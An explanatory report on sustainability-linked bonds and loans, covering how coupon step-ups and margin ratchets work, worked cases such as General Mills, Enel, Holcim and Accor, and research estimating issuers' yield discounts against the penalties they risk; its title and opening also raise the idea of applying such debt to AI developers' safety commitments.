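# Penalties and issuer gains in sustainability-linked debt, and what they imply for AI developers

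## How a missed target changes the interest on a bond or loan

Sustainability-linked debt is borrowing whose interest cost depends on whether the borrower reaches a stated environmental or social goal. For example, a company might promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a fifth within five years and agree to pay its lenders slightly more if it fails. The debt can be a sustainability-linked bond, which the company sells to investors, or a sustainability-linked loan, which it takes from banks. Most targets so far concern climate, but a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could tie its interest cost to its safety commitments instead. The results for food makers and power companies that already use this kind of debt help show how much that would achieve.

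### Bonds, loans and basis points

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company pays investors interest on fixed dates and repays the sum it borrowed at maturity. The bond's stated interest rate is its coupon. A 2.25% coupon on $500 million costs the company $11.25 million a year. The yield is the annual return an investor earns at the price they paid. An investor who pays $95 for a bond that will repay $100 earns the extra $5 as well as the coupon, so the yield is higher than the coupon. The company's cost of borrowing is the yield that investors demand on the day it sells the bond.

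Bankers measure small differences in interest rates in basis points (bp). One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 25 bp on $100 million is $250,000 a year.

Most bank loans to companies carry a floating rate. The borrower pays a reference rate, which moves with market interest rates, plus a margin, the bank's charge for lending to that company. Many large companies also keep a revolving credit facility, a credit line they can draw, repay and draw again. They often leave it undrawn and pay the banks a fee to keep it open.

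### From the choice of target to the step-up

The issuer of a sustainability-linked bond first chooses an indicator, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and sets a target for it. Many issuers follow voluntary principles published by the International Capital Market Association, a trade body. The association advises issuers to disclose at least three years of past figures and to pick targets that go beyond business as usual. Before the sale, the issuer usually pays an outside firm for an opinion on the target.

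A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond may spend the money on anything, whereas the issuer of the better-known green bond must spend it on green projects. Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, point out that a green bond places no limit on what the company does after it has funded those projects. Investors in a sustainability-linked bond give up control over how the money is spent in exchange for some influence over the company's later conduct.

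For the first few years, the company pays the ordinary coupon and reports its progress. On the observation date, the indicator must be at or beyond the target. An independent verifier checks the figure, and the company publishes the result and notifies the bondholders. If the company missed the target, the coupon rises and usually stays higher until maturity.

When a bond has a single observation date, a company that reaches its target a year late keeps paying the higher coupon, but one that meets it on time pays nothing extra even if its emissions later rise again. The extra interest normally goes to the bondholders, so they profit when the company misses its target. A minority of issuers promise to make a donation or buy carbon offsets instead, in which case investors gain nothing from a miss.

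The Italian energy company Enel missed its emissions targets, which triggered a step-up of 25 bp on ten of its bonds in April 2024. Feldhütter and colleagues estimate the additional interest at €25 million.

### General Mills' bond of October 2021

The American food company General Mills issued a fairly typical sustainability-linked bond. According to its *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the US securities regulator, the company agreed on 5 October 2021 to sell $500 million of notes due in 2031, with a 2.25% coupon paid twice a year. The coupon would rise by 25 basis points, the most common increase for such bonds, from 14 April 2026 if General Mills failed to cut certain emissions by 21% from their 2020 level.

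The target covered Scope 1 emissions, which come mainly from fuel the company burns itself, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from the energy it buys, mostly electricity. The observation date was 25 May 2025, the end of the company's financial year. ISS ESG's *Second Party Opinion* (2021), the outside review that General Mills commissioned, says the step-up would apply if the company missed the target, did not publish an independent verification in time, or did not notify bondholders that it had met the target. The company therefore could not avoid the penalty by staying silent. The terms did allow it to exclude the effects of certain large acquisitions or changes in the law from the calculation.

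A miss would have cost General Mills an extra $1.25 million a year in interest. It would have raised each of the eleven half-yearly coupons from April 2026 to maturity by $625,000, for a total of $6.875 million.

ISS ESG judged the target ambitious compared with those of other food companies and with the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The target looked less ambitious against the company's own record, because Scope 1 and 2 emissions had fallen by 7.7% a year between 2018 and 2020 and the target required a fall of only 4.7% a year from then on. The 2020 baseline also made the target easier to meet, because emissions had risen by 5.6% that year. Measured from 2019, the same target amounts to a cut of about 17%. ISS ESG softened its verdict on the grounds that further cuts would need new capital and a significant transformation of the company's plants.

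The target in General Mills' bond covered only Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which made up about 4% of the company's total. The other 96% were Scope 3 emissions, which arise elsewhere in the chain from farm to kitchen. General Mills explained that the accounting rules for measures such as regenerative farming were still in development, which is a fair reason to leave Scope 3 out of a contract that depends on one number.

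General Mills met the target with a great deal to spare. In General Mills' *Global Responsibility Report 2026* (2026), the company gives Scope 1 and 2 emissions for fiscal 2025 as 55% below the 2020 level, against the 21% it had promised. The figures by scope, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, are these:

| Emissions | Fiscal 2020 (restated) | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 332,000 | 339,000 | +2% |
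| Scope 2 | 461,000 | 16,000 | −97% |
| Scope 3 | 11,931,000 | 10,613,000 | −11% |
| Total | 12,724,000 | 10,968,000 | −14% |

General Mills has raised its 2020 baseline since the bond sale to reflect changes in its business and methods. Its Scope 1 and 2 emissions are still down 52% from the original baseline of about 747,000 tonnes. An outside firm, Apex Companies, verifies the emissions data. The coupon should therefore still be 2.25%, unless the company failed to meet the publication or notice requirement.

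The entire cut came from Scope 2 emissions. Emissions from fuel rose slightly, and energy use in the company's plants fell only from 2.67 to 2.64 million megawatt-hours, on figures that General Mills has not adjusted for acquisitions. Scope 2 emissions fell because the company now holds renewable energy certificates for 98% of the electricity it uses, and its accounting method counts that electricity as nearly free of emissions. Most of the certificates come from long-term contracts with wind farms. These contracts may well have helped to get wind farms built, so the cut is not purely an accounting effect, but it falls well short of the changes to the plants that ISS ESG had in mind.

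The step-up probably deserves little credit for any of this. General Mills already had two wind contracts of this kind when ISS ESG reviewed the bond in September 2021. It had also already committed to cutting Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% by 2030. The bond's target of 21% by 2025 is half that cut in half the time, so meeting it required only steady progress towards the existing commitment.

General Mills' goal for its entire value chain is a 30% cut in emissions by 2030. A bond that followed the same pattern but covered all these emissions would have required half that cut, 15%, by 2025. The company reached 14%, so on those figures the bond's interest rate would have risen.

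### How a loan margin moves

A sustainability-linked loan begins in much the same way, except that the company negotiates the indicator with its banks rather than the bond market. The borrower then usually reports its figures to the banks after each financial year, and the result sets the margin for the following year. The clause that adjusts the margin is called the margin ratchet. It can often move the margin up or down, so a borrower that meets its targets pays a little less than the original margin and one that misses them pays a little more.

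Suppose a company has drawn $200 million at a margin of 120 bp, with a ratchet of 5 bp either way, which is within the usual range of 2.5 to 10 bp. If it meets its target, the margin falls to 115 bp and it saves $100,000 over the year. If it misses, the margin rises to 125 bp and it pays $100,000 more. Unlike the bond issuer, the company is tested again twelve months later, so one missed target does not commit it to the higher rate for the rest of the term. It can also lower its rate by meeting the target, whereas the issuer of a typical bond can only avoid an increase.

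In April 2021, six months before its bond, General Mills renewed a $2.7 billion five-year revolving credit facility and tied its price to two measures, greenhouse gas emissions from the company's own operations and its use of renewable electricity. The contract contains a matrix that adjusts the fees as well as the interest rate, according to the legal blog Eye on ESG. The fees matter because a company that never draws on its facility pays no margin. Wind certificates that lowered General Mills's Scope 2 emissions would have counted towards both of the loan's measures and towards the bond's target.

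Loan terms are also easier to change than bond terms. A loan is between a company and a group of banks that know one another, and they can renegotiate the terms or drop the sustainability clause at the next renewal. Bondholders are scattered and anonymous, so a bond's terms usually don't change after issue.

### How much of this debt there is

Sustainability-linked bonds date from 2018. Feldhütter and colleagues count 722 issued between then and early March 2024, worth $273 billion. Half came from Europe, a third from Asia and 12% from North America. According to ICE, the exchange and data company, issuance fell in 2025 for the fourth year running, which puts the peak in 2021. ISS-Corporate's *Sustainable Finance Market Highlights* (2026), drawing on estimates by the International Capital Market Association, puts the 2025 fall at 24% and the bonds' share of that year's labelled bond market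 (green, social, sustainability and sustainability-linked bonds) at 3%. European issuance in the first quarter of 2026 was €0.52 billion, nearly 90% less than a year earlier, according to AFME's *Sustainable Finance Report* (2026).

The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit that counts only bonds that pass its own screen, recorded a rise instead of a decline, from $9.5 billion in the whole of 2024 to $11.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025. A $1.2 billion sale by the government of Slovenia accounts for part of that increase. If the total fell while the screened part grew, then most of the bonds that disappeared would have failed the screen. That is a more encouraging reading of the decline, but the amounts are small enough that a few large deals could reverse the pattern.

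Sustainability-linked loans are a far bigger market than sustainability-linked bonds. Byrne's *Sustainable Lending Weathers Market Slowdown* puts sustainable lending of all kinds at $749 billion in 2025, with linked loans making up 52%. That is about $390 billion in one year, well above what linked bonds raised in their first six years. Even so, linked lending was down $279 billion from 2024, and the number of deals fell by 42% to 486. Bloomberg's *Global ESG-Bond Issuance Stalls for First Time Since 2022* (2025) reports a smaller fall, of about 30% in the year to early November, though data providers rarely agree on what to count.

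The decline continued into 2026. In Europe, linked and green loans together were 49% lower in the second quarter than a year before, according to AFME (2026). In the United States, lenders and borrowers took up linked loans quickly in 2021, but by 2024 many of the most creditworthy borrowers had begun removing the sustainability-linked clauses from their credit agreements. *Global Sustainable Finance*, from the Loan Market Association (LMA), attributes the removals to growing doubt that the benefits justified the costs. American sustainable lending of all types totaled $51.42 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

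### What the borrower stands to gain and lose

That doubt is a little surprising, given how small the sums at risk are. General Mills would have paid $1.25 million a year for missing its target, which is roughly equal to 35 minutes of its sales.

If investors accept a lower yield because a bond carries the sustainability label, the company saves money over the bond's whole life, whether or not it later meets the target. On General Mills' $500 million bond, each basis point of yield discount would be worth $50,000 a year, or $500,000 over ten years. A discount of about 14 bp would have covered the entire penalty. If the company had thought its chance of missing the target was one in four, a discount of less than 4 bp would have covered the expected penalty. Reputation and access to new investors could add to the gain, while the costs of measuring, verifying and reporting would reduce it.

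Does the borrower gain more from the label than it can lose by missing the target? And can such a small loss change the borrower's behavior?

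## What a bond step-up costs the issuer

The cost of missing a target depends as much on how long the issuer pays the higher coupon as on how much the coupon rises. The duration varies widely between bonds, but most issuers use the same increase.

### How 25 basis points became the norm

Feldhütter and colleagues count 427 bonds with a coupon step-up through March 2024. The step-up is exactly 25 bp for 52% of them, less for 28% and more for 18%, and its size is missing for the rest. Smaller step-ups tend to come with smaller bonds. Bonds with step-ups below 25 bp raised $217 million each on average, while those at 25 bp raised about $600 million each and so account for two thirds of the money.

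Other counts also put the typical step-up at about 25 bp. Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2024), which covers the market to November 2023, gives an average of 24.8 bp per target. The lowest step-up is 1.5 bp, for the drug maker Teva, and the highest is 150 bp, for the Swiss cement company Holcim. The OECD's *Key issues in the sustainable bond markets* covers 57 sustainability-linked bonds, with step-ups of between 5 and 85 bp and 54% at exactly 25 bp.

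Two studies seem to disagree that 25 bp is the usual step-up, but the difference probably comes from what they count. Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, in *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, report an average step-up of only 13.3 bp for 561 bonds from 2019 to 2025. However, at least a quarter of those bonds, but less than half, have no step-up. Without them the average must be between about 18 and 27 bp, so this result doesn't show that the usual step-up has shrunk. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, found a step-up of exactly 25 bp on only 133 of 377 bonds by June 2022. But they counted more bonds below 25 bp than Feldhütter and colleagues did over a longer period, which suggests that the two teams classify bonds differently.

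Nobody seems to have calculated the 25 bp step-up. In Euromoney's *Will complacent SLB structures wreck the market?*, the Crédit Agricole banker Gordon Kingsley says "everyone followed the original Enel format", the terms of Enel's first such bond, in 2019. Peter Borgesi of Société Générale calls the number arbitrary but accepted by investors and issuers. Djellil Bouzidi, who advised Chile's government on its sustainability-linked bond, recalls asking one company's climate team why it had chosen 25 bp and hearing that their banker had called it a constant they couldn't question. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* also finds no clear rationale, and cites the OECD's suggestion that the habit reflects a young market.

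Some of the same people would prefer a step-up that varies from bond to bond. Kingsley suggests 15 bp for a company with a strong credit rating and 35 to 75 bp for one rated just below investment grade (the category for fairly safe borrowers). Bouzidi would set the step-up at a tenth of the coupon, so a bond paying 5% would have a step-up of 50 bp.

Bouzidi's proposal addresses the fact that a 25 bp step-up looks large next to a low coupon and small next to a high one. It would have raised General Mills' 2.25% coupon by about 11%, but it would raise an 8% coupon by only about 3%. When the clothing retailer H&M sold a €500 million bond in 2021, 25 bp equaled all of the extra yield it paid over the market benchmark. H&M's borrowing costs have since risen, so the same step-up would now be a much smaller fraction of them. Borgesi replies that the step-up costs the same amount of money whether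 the coupon is 2% or 8%, and he is right when the aim is to measure what an issuer can lose. The ratio of the step-up to the coupon depends heavily on interest rates on the day of the sale.

### From basis points to money

The maximum penalty on a bond with one target is:

maximum penalty = principal × step-up × years left after the step-up date

For General Mills this is $500 million × 0.0025 × 5.5, the same $6.875 million as before, or 1.375% of the sum it borrowed. If a bond has several targets, the maximum penalty is the sum of the products for each target. In the OECD sample, 39% of sustainability-linked bonds have one target, about a third have two, and the rest have three.

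The company would pay this money years after the sale, so the penalty is worth less on the day it decides to issue. Its present value is the sum of the extra coupon payments, each divided by (1 + r/2)ⁿ, where r is the annual discount rate and n is the number of half-years until the payment. General Mills' eleven extra payments of $625,000 would have fallen between 10 and 20 half-years after the sale. Their present value is $5.8 million at a discount rate of 2.25%, the bond's own coupon rate, and $4.8 million at 5%.

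The company's own borrowing rate is a reasonable discount rate because it includes the risk of default, and a company that goes bankrupt before the step-up date never pays the step-up. Feldhütter and colleagues discount the penalty payments for default risk in their pricing model for the same reason. They then multiply each discounted payment by the probability that the company misses its target. If General Mills had a one-in-four chance of missing its target, its expected cost on the day of the sale would have been about $1.5 million.

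A step-up of 25 bp also costs the issuer less than 25 bp a year on average, because it applies for only part of the bond's life. General Mills would have paid it for the last 5.5 of ten years, which averages 13.75 bp a year over the whole term (25 × 5.5/10). Kölbel and Lambillon call this average the time-weighted step-up. It is the right number to compare with a yield discount, because the issuer receives the discount for the bond's whole life.

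General Mills' bond was stricter than most by this measure. In Kölbel and Lambillon's sample of 145 bonds, the average step-up is 25.7 bp and applies for 3.0 years of a 7.1-year term, or about 11 bp a year over the full term. The average maximum penalty is $4.1 million, on bonds that average $408 million. Climate Bonds Initiative's average is higher, at roughly $10 million a bond, based on $4.2 billion of potential penalties across 425 bonds. A minority of very large or long bonds raise that average, and most of the 425 have a maximum penalty well below it.

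An issuer can reduce the penalty further by repaying the bond early. The OECD's *Trends in the sustainable bond markets* finds that 79% of corporate sustainability-linked issuance includes this option.

### Large step-ups that last a short time

A late target date can limit the penalty, as it does for Holcim's bond of November 2020. The company borrowed €850 million until 2031 at a coupon of 0.5%, and promised to cut its emissions to 475 kg of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement-like material by 2030. According to Kölbel and Lambillon, the coupon rises by 75 bp if it fails. That is three times the usual step-up and would more than double the interest on the bond. But because the target date is 2030 and the bond matures in 2031, Holcim would pay the higher rate for only about one year. The maximum penalty is therefore about €6.4 million, or 0.75% of the principal, a smaller share than General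 Mills faced with its 25 bp step-up.

Public Power Corporation, Greece's state-owned electricity company, chose a smaller step-up with an earlier target date. It sold a €775 million five-year bond in March 2021 and promised to cut its direct carbon dioxide emissions by 40% before the end of 2022. According to Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work*, the company missed the target and the coupon rose by 50 bp from 2023. The company estimated that this would cost about €4 million a year until the bond matured in 2026 (S&P Global, 2023). Over three years, the total is almost twice Holcim's maximum penalty, even though the bond was smaller.

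More recently, the French hotel group Accor missed both emissions targets, the only targets in a €700 million bond it sold in 2021. Each miss adds 12.5 bp to the coupon. The extra interest is €1.75 million in both 2027 and 2028, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Air France KLM and Accor to pay bond penalties after missing climate goals*. The total cost is 0.5% of what Accor borrowed.

| Bond | Step-up if all targets missed | Years at the higher coupon | Maximum penalty | Share of principal | Step-up spread over the bond's life |
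|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Mills, $500 million | 25 bp | 5.5 of 10 | $6.9 million | 1.4% | 13.75 bp |
| Holcim, €850 million | 75 bp | about 1 of 10.5 | €6.4 million | 0.75% | about 7 bp |
| Public Power Corporation, €775 million | 50 bp | about 3 of 5 | €11.6 million | 1.5% | about 30 bp |
| Accor, €700 million | 25 bp | 2 of 7 | €3.5 million | 0.5% | about 7 bp |

A late target date can have a legitimate reason. Many companies set their climate goals for 2030, and a company whose bond matures in 2031 can only test such a goal near the end of the bond's term. But a late date means the issuer needs a much larger step-up to put the same money at risk. If General Mills had tested its target with only one year left, it would have needed a step-up of 137.5 bp to match the penalty it agreed to.

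Chile's government seems to have set its step-ups with the present value of the penalty in mind. It has sold four sustainability-linked bonds whose annual step-ups differ but whose penalties have a similar present value, according to Borgesi in Euromoney. Companies could easily do the same, but many use 25 bp whatever the dates, which suggests that few start from the sum they want to put at risk.

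### Premiums, donations and carbon offsets

Some issuers replace the step-up with a single payment. The most common form is a redemption premium, which the company pays on top of the principal when it repays the bond. Feldhütter and colleagues count 86 bonds with a premium or similar cash payment. According to ABN AMRO, Enel and the jewelry company Pandora have both used premiums at maturity.

A premium is a share of the principal and applies once, so it is easier to interpret than a step-up, whose total cost depends on how many coupons remain. The two are easy to confuse. The shipping companies Wallenius and Klaveness each agreed to a premium of 150 bp, due in full at the end. Relative to principal, that is only slightly more than General Mills' step-up of 25 bp a year over five and a half years, even though 150 bp is six times the standard step-up of 25 bp.

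Another 62 bonds in Feldhütter and colleagues' count require the company to donate money or buy carbon offsets if it misses its target. Issuers gave the researchers two reasons for choosing this form. First, a step-up rewards investors for the company's failure. Second, if the coupon depends on a sustainability target, some investors may have to account for the bond as a derivative and regularly revalue it at market prices.

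Donations can also be very cheap. The OECD sample contains three bonds of this kind, with single payments of 10, 20 and 25 bp. On a $500 million bond, a single payment of 25 bp costs $1.25 million. General Mills would have paid that amount every year for five and a half years. An investor who sees "25 bp" in a summary of the terms could easily miss whether it is paid once or every year.

A few bonds can reward the issuer with a lower coupon. Feldhütter and colleagues count 68 whose coupon can rise or fall and eight whose coupon can only fall. The reductions tend to be small, averaging 12 bp according to Climate Bonds Initiative. Kingsley, who worked on a two-way bond for Uruguay's government, says some investors cannot hold a bond whose coupon might drop below its starting level.

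### The penalty as a share of all interest

Managers are likely to compare the penalty with the company's total interest expense. Feldhütter and colleagues add the $1.25 million a year on General Mills' bond to up to $1 million a year on its sustainability-linked loan, which they put at $1 billion with a maximum penalty of 10 bp. Missing the targets on both would have cost up to $2.25 million a year, or 0.52% of the company's 2021 interest expense of $430.9 million.

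The result doesn't depend much on the size of the loan. If General Mills had drawn all $2.7 billion of its credit line, and the same 10 bp had applied, the combined penalty would have been $3.95 million, still less than 1% of its 2021 interest. Interest usually reduces taxable profit, so the cost after tax would have been lower.

Enel's step-up costs it €25 million a year, which is far more in money but about the same in proportion. Feldhütter and colleagues calculate that it equals 0.44% of the company's interest expense. The step-up applied to five euro bonds worth €5.75 billion, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that the missed target also affected dollar bonds worth $4.75 billion. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* puts the total cost at up to about €96 million if every bond stays outstanding to maturity.

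On the euro bonds themselves the rise was steep, because their coupons had been between zero and 0.5%. It was small for the company because those bonds are a small part of what it owes. The relationship is simple:

penalty as a share of interest = share of debt with the step-up × step-up ÷ average interest rate

If a company pays 4% interest on average and attaches a 25 bp step-up to a tenth of its debt, missing the target would raise its interest bill by about 0.6%. Attaching the same step-up to all of its debt would make the increase 6.25%. An issuer can therefore increase the penalty's effect by covering more of its debt as well as by raising the step-up. Enel did this more than any other issuer, with €29.5 billion of sustainability-linked bonds by GlobalCapital's count. If all of them had stepped up by 25 bp at once, the cost would have been about €74 million a year, or 1.3% of its interest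 expense.

### How a credit downgrade compares

Coupon step-ups are older than sustainability-linked debt. Many ordinary bonds raise the coupon if a rating agency downgrades the issuer. A common version in the United States adds 25 bp for each step, or notch, by which Moody's or S&P cuts the rating below investment grade. Each agency's cuts count separately, and the total increase usually stops at 200 bp.

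Suppose a company has a $500 million bond with this clause. If both agencies cut its rating to one notch below investment grade, the coupon rises by 50 bp and the company pays an extra $2.5 million a year, twice what General Mills would have paid for missing its emissions target. At the 200 bp cap, the company pays an extra $10 million a year, or $55 million over five and a half years, compared with the $6.875 million General Mills had at risk.

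The timing of a rating-based step-up is also harsher, because a downgrade can raise the coupon at any point in the bond's life, whereas most companies with sustainability-linked bonds face only one or two tests, on dates they chose. But the coupon normally comes back down if the agencies restore the rating, while a company that misses a sustainability target usually pays the higher rate until maturity.

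The higher coupon after a downgrade compensates investors for a greater risk of not being repaid. A missed emissions target may not increase that risk, so investors have less reason to insist on a large step-up. A very large one could even harm investors if the issuer is already weak, because such a company needs to remain able to service its debt, as Climate Bonds Initiative points out. This is not much of a constraint for a company with a sound credit rating. Issuers of ordinary bonds already agree to coupon increases of up to eight times the standard 25 bp.

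## Whether sustainability-linked bonds are cheaper to issue

General Mills could have paid the full $6.875 million penalty on its bond and still saved money if investors had accepted a low enough yield at the sale. Estimates of the average yield discount for the sustainability-linked label range from almost nothing to 46 bp. At 46 bp, an issuer could miss its target and still save much more in interest than it paid in penalties.

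### The discount that would cover a certain miss

An issuer that is certain to miss its target still profits if its yield discount is larger than the time-weighted step-up (the step-up averaged over the bond's whole term). For General Mills, the time-weighted step-up is 13.75 bp. With a discount of 20 bp, the company would have saved $10 million over ten years and kept about $3.1 million of it after paying the maximum penalty. With a discount of 10 bp, it would have saved $5 million and, after the same penalty, ended up $1.9 million worse off than with an ordinary bond.

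Discounting both the savings and the penalty at 5% lowers this threshold to about 12 bp, because the penalty comes years later. Before discounting, the threshold is about 7 bp for Holcim and about 30 bp for Public Power Corporation.

Most issuers don't expect to miss, so a smaller discount can still leave them better off. But part of any discount is simply a fair price for the step-up. Suppose investors think General Mills has a 30% chance of missing its target. They then expect extra interest worth 30% of 13.75 bp, or about 4 bp a year, and should accept a starting yield 4 bp lower even if they care nothing about emissions. On average, the company will pay those 4 bp back. Leaving aside any extra that investors pay or demand for bearing the risk:

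yield discount = label discount + chance of a miss × time-weighted step-up

The average issuer gains only the label discount. A company that knows it will meet its target gains more, since it keeps both parts.

### Yields on the day of sale

The ideal test would compare two bonds that the same company sold on the same day, identical except for the sustainability target. Companies almost never sell such pairs, so researchers often compare each sustainability-linked bond with an ordinary bond that the same company sold at another time.

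Kölbel and Lambillon built 145 such pairs from 115 issuers, using linked bonds from 2019 to June 2022. The two bonds in a pair have the same currency, coupon type and rank among creditors. They were sold at most five years apart, and their maturities differ by at most three years. The linked bonds yielded 2.62% on average and the ordinary ones 2.71%. That 9 bp gap is not statistically significant, as its standard error (a measure of sampling noise) is 7 bp.

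The linked bond was issued 528 days after its partner on average, and interest rates can change a lot in that time. When Kölbel and Lambillon control for risk-free rates and credit conditions on each sale date, the discount grows to 21.5 bp and becomes significant. Bonds from 2021 show a discount of at least 31 bp in every version of the calculation, but bonds from the first half of 2022 show none. Before the controls, the 2022 bonds yielded 42 bp more than their partners. After the controls, the gap is 1 bp. Because the controls change the 2022 estimate by 41 bp, they have to be very accurate to measure a discount of 10 or 20 bp.

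The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. An early version with 102 bonds put the average discount at 29.2 bp, according to *The Sustainium Effect and Step-up Penalties of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Kocyigit, Schiereck and Hachenberg). A 2023 version still has the 21.5 bp estimate, according to *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024). The drop to 9 bp probably reflects the 2022 bonds added to the sample later.

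Kocyigit and colleagues repeated the exercise with 90 pairs from 2021 to 2023 and somewhat stricter matching. They compared spreads over government bonds, which removes most of the effect of changing interest rates. The linked bonds' spreads were 8 bp lower on average, which was again not significant, and the median difference was only 1 bp. Spreads were 42 bp lower in 2021 and not significantly different in 2022, a pattern much like Kölbel and Lambillon's. In 2023 the linked bonds' spreads were 24 bp higher, but that year has only 20 pairs and the difference is significant in one statistical test and not in another. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence of a surcharge, though better evidence that the 2021 discount had gone.

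With controls, Kocyigit and colleagues find a discount of 13 to 30 bp for the whole period, but the evidence for both ends of this range is weak. The 13 bp figure is statistically significant only because they use one-tailed tests, which rule out in advance that linked bonds could be more expensive to issue. The 30 bp figure comes from only 40 pairs.

Gonzalez-Ramirez and Wald (2025), in *Issuers Reach for Features when Spreads are High*, got a larger sample by comparing mostly across companies. They compared 325 linked bonds from 2019 to 2023 with 6,316 ordinary ones and estimate that the linked bonds' spreads were 29 to 46 bp lower. But the average issuer of a linked bond has a Moody's rating of B3, well into speculative grade, while the average issuer of an ordinary bond has Baa2, which is investment grade. The result therefore depends on how well the regression controls for credit risk.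 Entering the rating as eight categories instead of a single number cuts the estimate from 46 to 32 bp, a change as large as General Mills' whole threshold.

Gonzalez-Ramirez and Wald also tried pairing bonds from the same issuer, but found few pairs and unstable results. They make a fair point that raw averages from such pairs could understate the discount. Companies seem more likely to choose labelled debt when credit spreads are high (the evidence is clearer for green bonds than for linked ones), so a linked bond may be compared with one the same company issued earlier, when spreads were lower.

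Kölbel and Lambillon find that an issuer's first linked bond earns a discount about 30 bp larger than its later ones. They read this as a reward for signalling commitment. The difference suggests that repeat issuers gained little or nothing. First-time issuers did not always get a discount either. The oil company Eni paid investors 3 to 5 bp extra on its first linked bond, according to a press report that Berrada and colleagues cite.

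### Savings against penalties

Kölbel and Lambillon convert their yield gap into dollars and compare it with the maximum penalty. The average issuer saves $7.1 million over the bond's life and would pay $4.1 million if it missed every target. They call the remaining $3 million a "free lunch".

Only 64 of the 145 bonds in the sample save their issuers more than the maximum penalty. The average bond does not, because its discount of 9.1 bp is smaller than its time-weighted step-up of 10.9 bp. For a bond of average size and term, those figures give a saving of about $2.6 million and a penalty of about $3.1 million. The $7.1 million average saving presumably comes from adding up the savings bond by bond, so that a few large, long bonds with big discounts raise the average.

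With the controlled discount of 21.5 bp, the same average bond would instead save about $6.2 million, twice its penalty. The case that issuers save more than the penalty therefore depends on the controls, and on 2021 in particular.

Kocyigit and colleagues do a similar calculation and get a similar result. Their average step-up of 26.3 bp applies for about 32% of the bond's life, which gives a threshold of 8.4 bp. The lowest discount they estimate with controls, 13 bp, is above this threshold, but the 8 bp discount they estimate without controls is below it.

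### What the label is worth by itself

To measure the label discount, researchers need to separate it from what investors pay for the chance of a higher coupon. Feldhütter and colleagues do this by looking at bonds whose penalty is a donation or a purchase of carbon offsets. Bondholders receive nothing if the issuer misses its target, so the penalty gives them no financial reason to accept a lower yield. If they still accept one, they must be paying for the label or for some other difference, such as how easily the bond trades.

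The researchers also avoid the problem of different sale dates by using prices from the secondary market, where investors trade bonds after the sale. For each linked bond and each day, they take two ordinary bonds from the same company, ideally one with a shorter maturity and one with a longer, and draw a straight line through their spreads. Suppose a linked bond has six years left, and the company's ordinary bonds with five and eight years left trade at spreads of 100 and 130 bp. An ordinary six-year bond should then trade at 110 bp. If the linked bond trades at 108 bp, its discount is 2 bp.

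The sample has 75 sustainability-linked bonds, which traded between April 2020 and March 2024. For the 24 with donation or offset penalties, the average label discount is 1.89 bp. On a $500 million bond, that is less than $95,000 a year.

Feldhütter and colleagues can't observe the label discount directly for the other 51 bonds, so they predict it from each company's size, credit rating and other features, using the pattern among the 24. The average prediction is 1.18 bp. This estimate is less secure because the 24 bonds come from only 18 companies, which are mostly Japanese and tend to be smaller and better rated than the rest. The features also explain only 18% of the variation in the discount, and about a third of the daily predictions are negative. Investors who choose a donation bond may care more about the label than others do, in which case 1.89 bp would be too high for the market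 as a whole. But even a figure several times larger would fall short of General Mills' threshold.

### The chance of a miss

The value of the step-up depends on how likely the company is to miss its target. Feldhütter and colleagues estimate that likelihood from issuers' published past figures, treating the indicator as a trend plus random yearly shocks.

General Mills' record illustrates the method. Its Scope 1 and 2 emissions were 0.88, 0.71 and 0.75 million tonnes in 2018, 2019 and 2020. They fell by an average of 0.065 million a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 million. If that trend continued, emissions in 2025 would be about 0.43 million tonnes, with a standard deviation of 0.15 × √5, or 0.33 million. The target of 0.59 million is half a standard deviation above the forecast, so the chance of a miss is about 31%. This is close to the 30% that would justify a discount of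 4 bp.

Three years of data are a weak basis for such a forecast, so Feldhütter and colleagues give a company's own estimate a weight of one quarter and the average across all targets three quarters. That average is 39% if companies carry on as before and 14% if they double their pace of improvement after issuing the bond. The researchers conclude that most targets are easy.

Issuers' reports on progress toward their targets are mixed. Feldhütter and colleagues cite a tracker from the bank NatWest in which 86% of selected European and American bonds were on track to meet their targets at the end of 2022. But Long and colleagues, who collected annual reports for bonds from 2019 to 2025, classify 58% of their 531 observations as behind schedule or missed. Some of those companies will catch up, and companies that report their progress may not be typical. If the true chance of a miss were 58%,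 though, the step-up alone would justify a discount of 8 bp on General Mills' bond instead of 4.

### What investors pay for a possible step-up

Feldhütter and colleagues find that sustainability-linked bonds with a cash penalty trade at an average of $0.58 more per $100 of face value than equivalent ordinary bonds. Investors pay about $0.06 of this for the label and $0.52 for the possible extra payments. The maximum penalty on these bonds averages about $1.04 per $100. An issuer with the average premium and the average maximum penalty would therefore lose $0.46 per $100 if it missed every target, or $2.3 million on a $500 million bond.

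The $0.58 may be too high. The linked bonds in the sample are about one year old on average, while the ordinary ones are about six. Newer bonds trade more often, and investors pay extra for bonds they can easily sell. Controlling for this eliminates the premium.

Paying $0.52 for a chance of receiving $1.04 makes sense if the chance is about half, but they estimate it at only 14% to 39%. They suggest that investors value the step-up as insurance, since it pays out when a company's sustainability record disappoints. They may be right, but the premium disappears under the trading controls, which points to a simpler explanation.

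Berrada and colleagues ask the same question about prices on the day of sale. They calculate two prices for each linked bond. The lower one is what an ordinary bond with the same starting coupon would fetch, as if the company were certain to meet its target. The upper one assumes that the company is certain to miss and adds the present value of the whole penalty. They then compute:

mispricing level = (issue price − lower price) ÷ (upper price − lower price)

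If the market yield for an ordinary General Mills bond had been 2.25%, the lower price would have been $100 and the upper price about $101.16. An issue price of $100.35 would give a mispricing level of 0.3, and investors should pay that price if they see a 30% chance of a miss. A level above 1 means that investors paid more than the bond could be worth even if the company were sure to miss, unless they value the label itself. This is the test for profiting despite a miss, using prices instead of yields.

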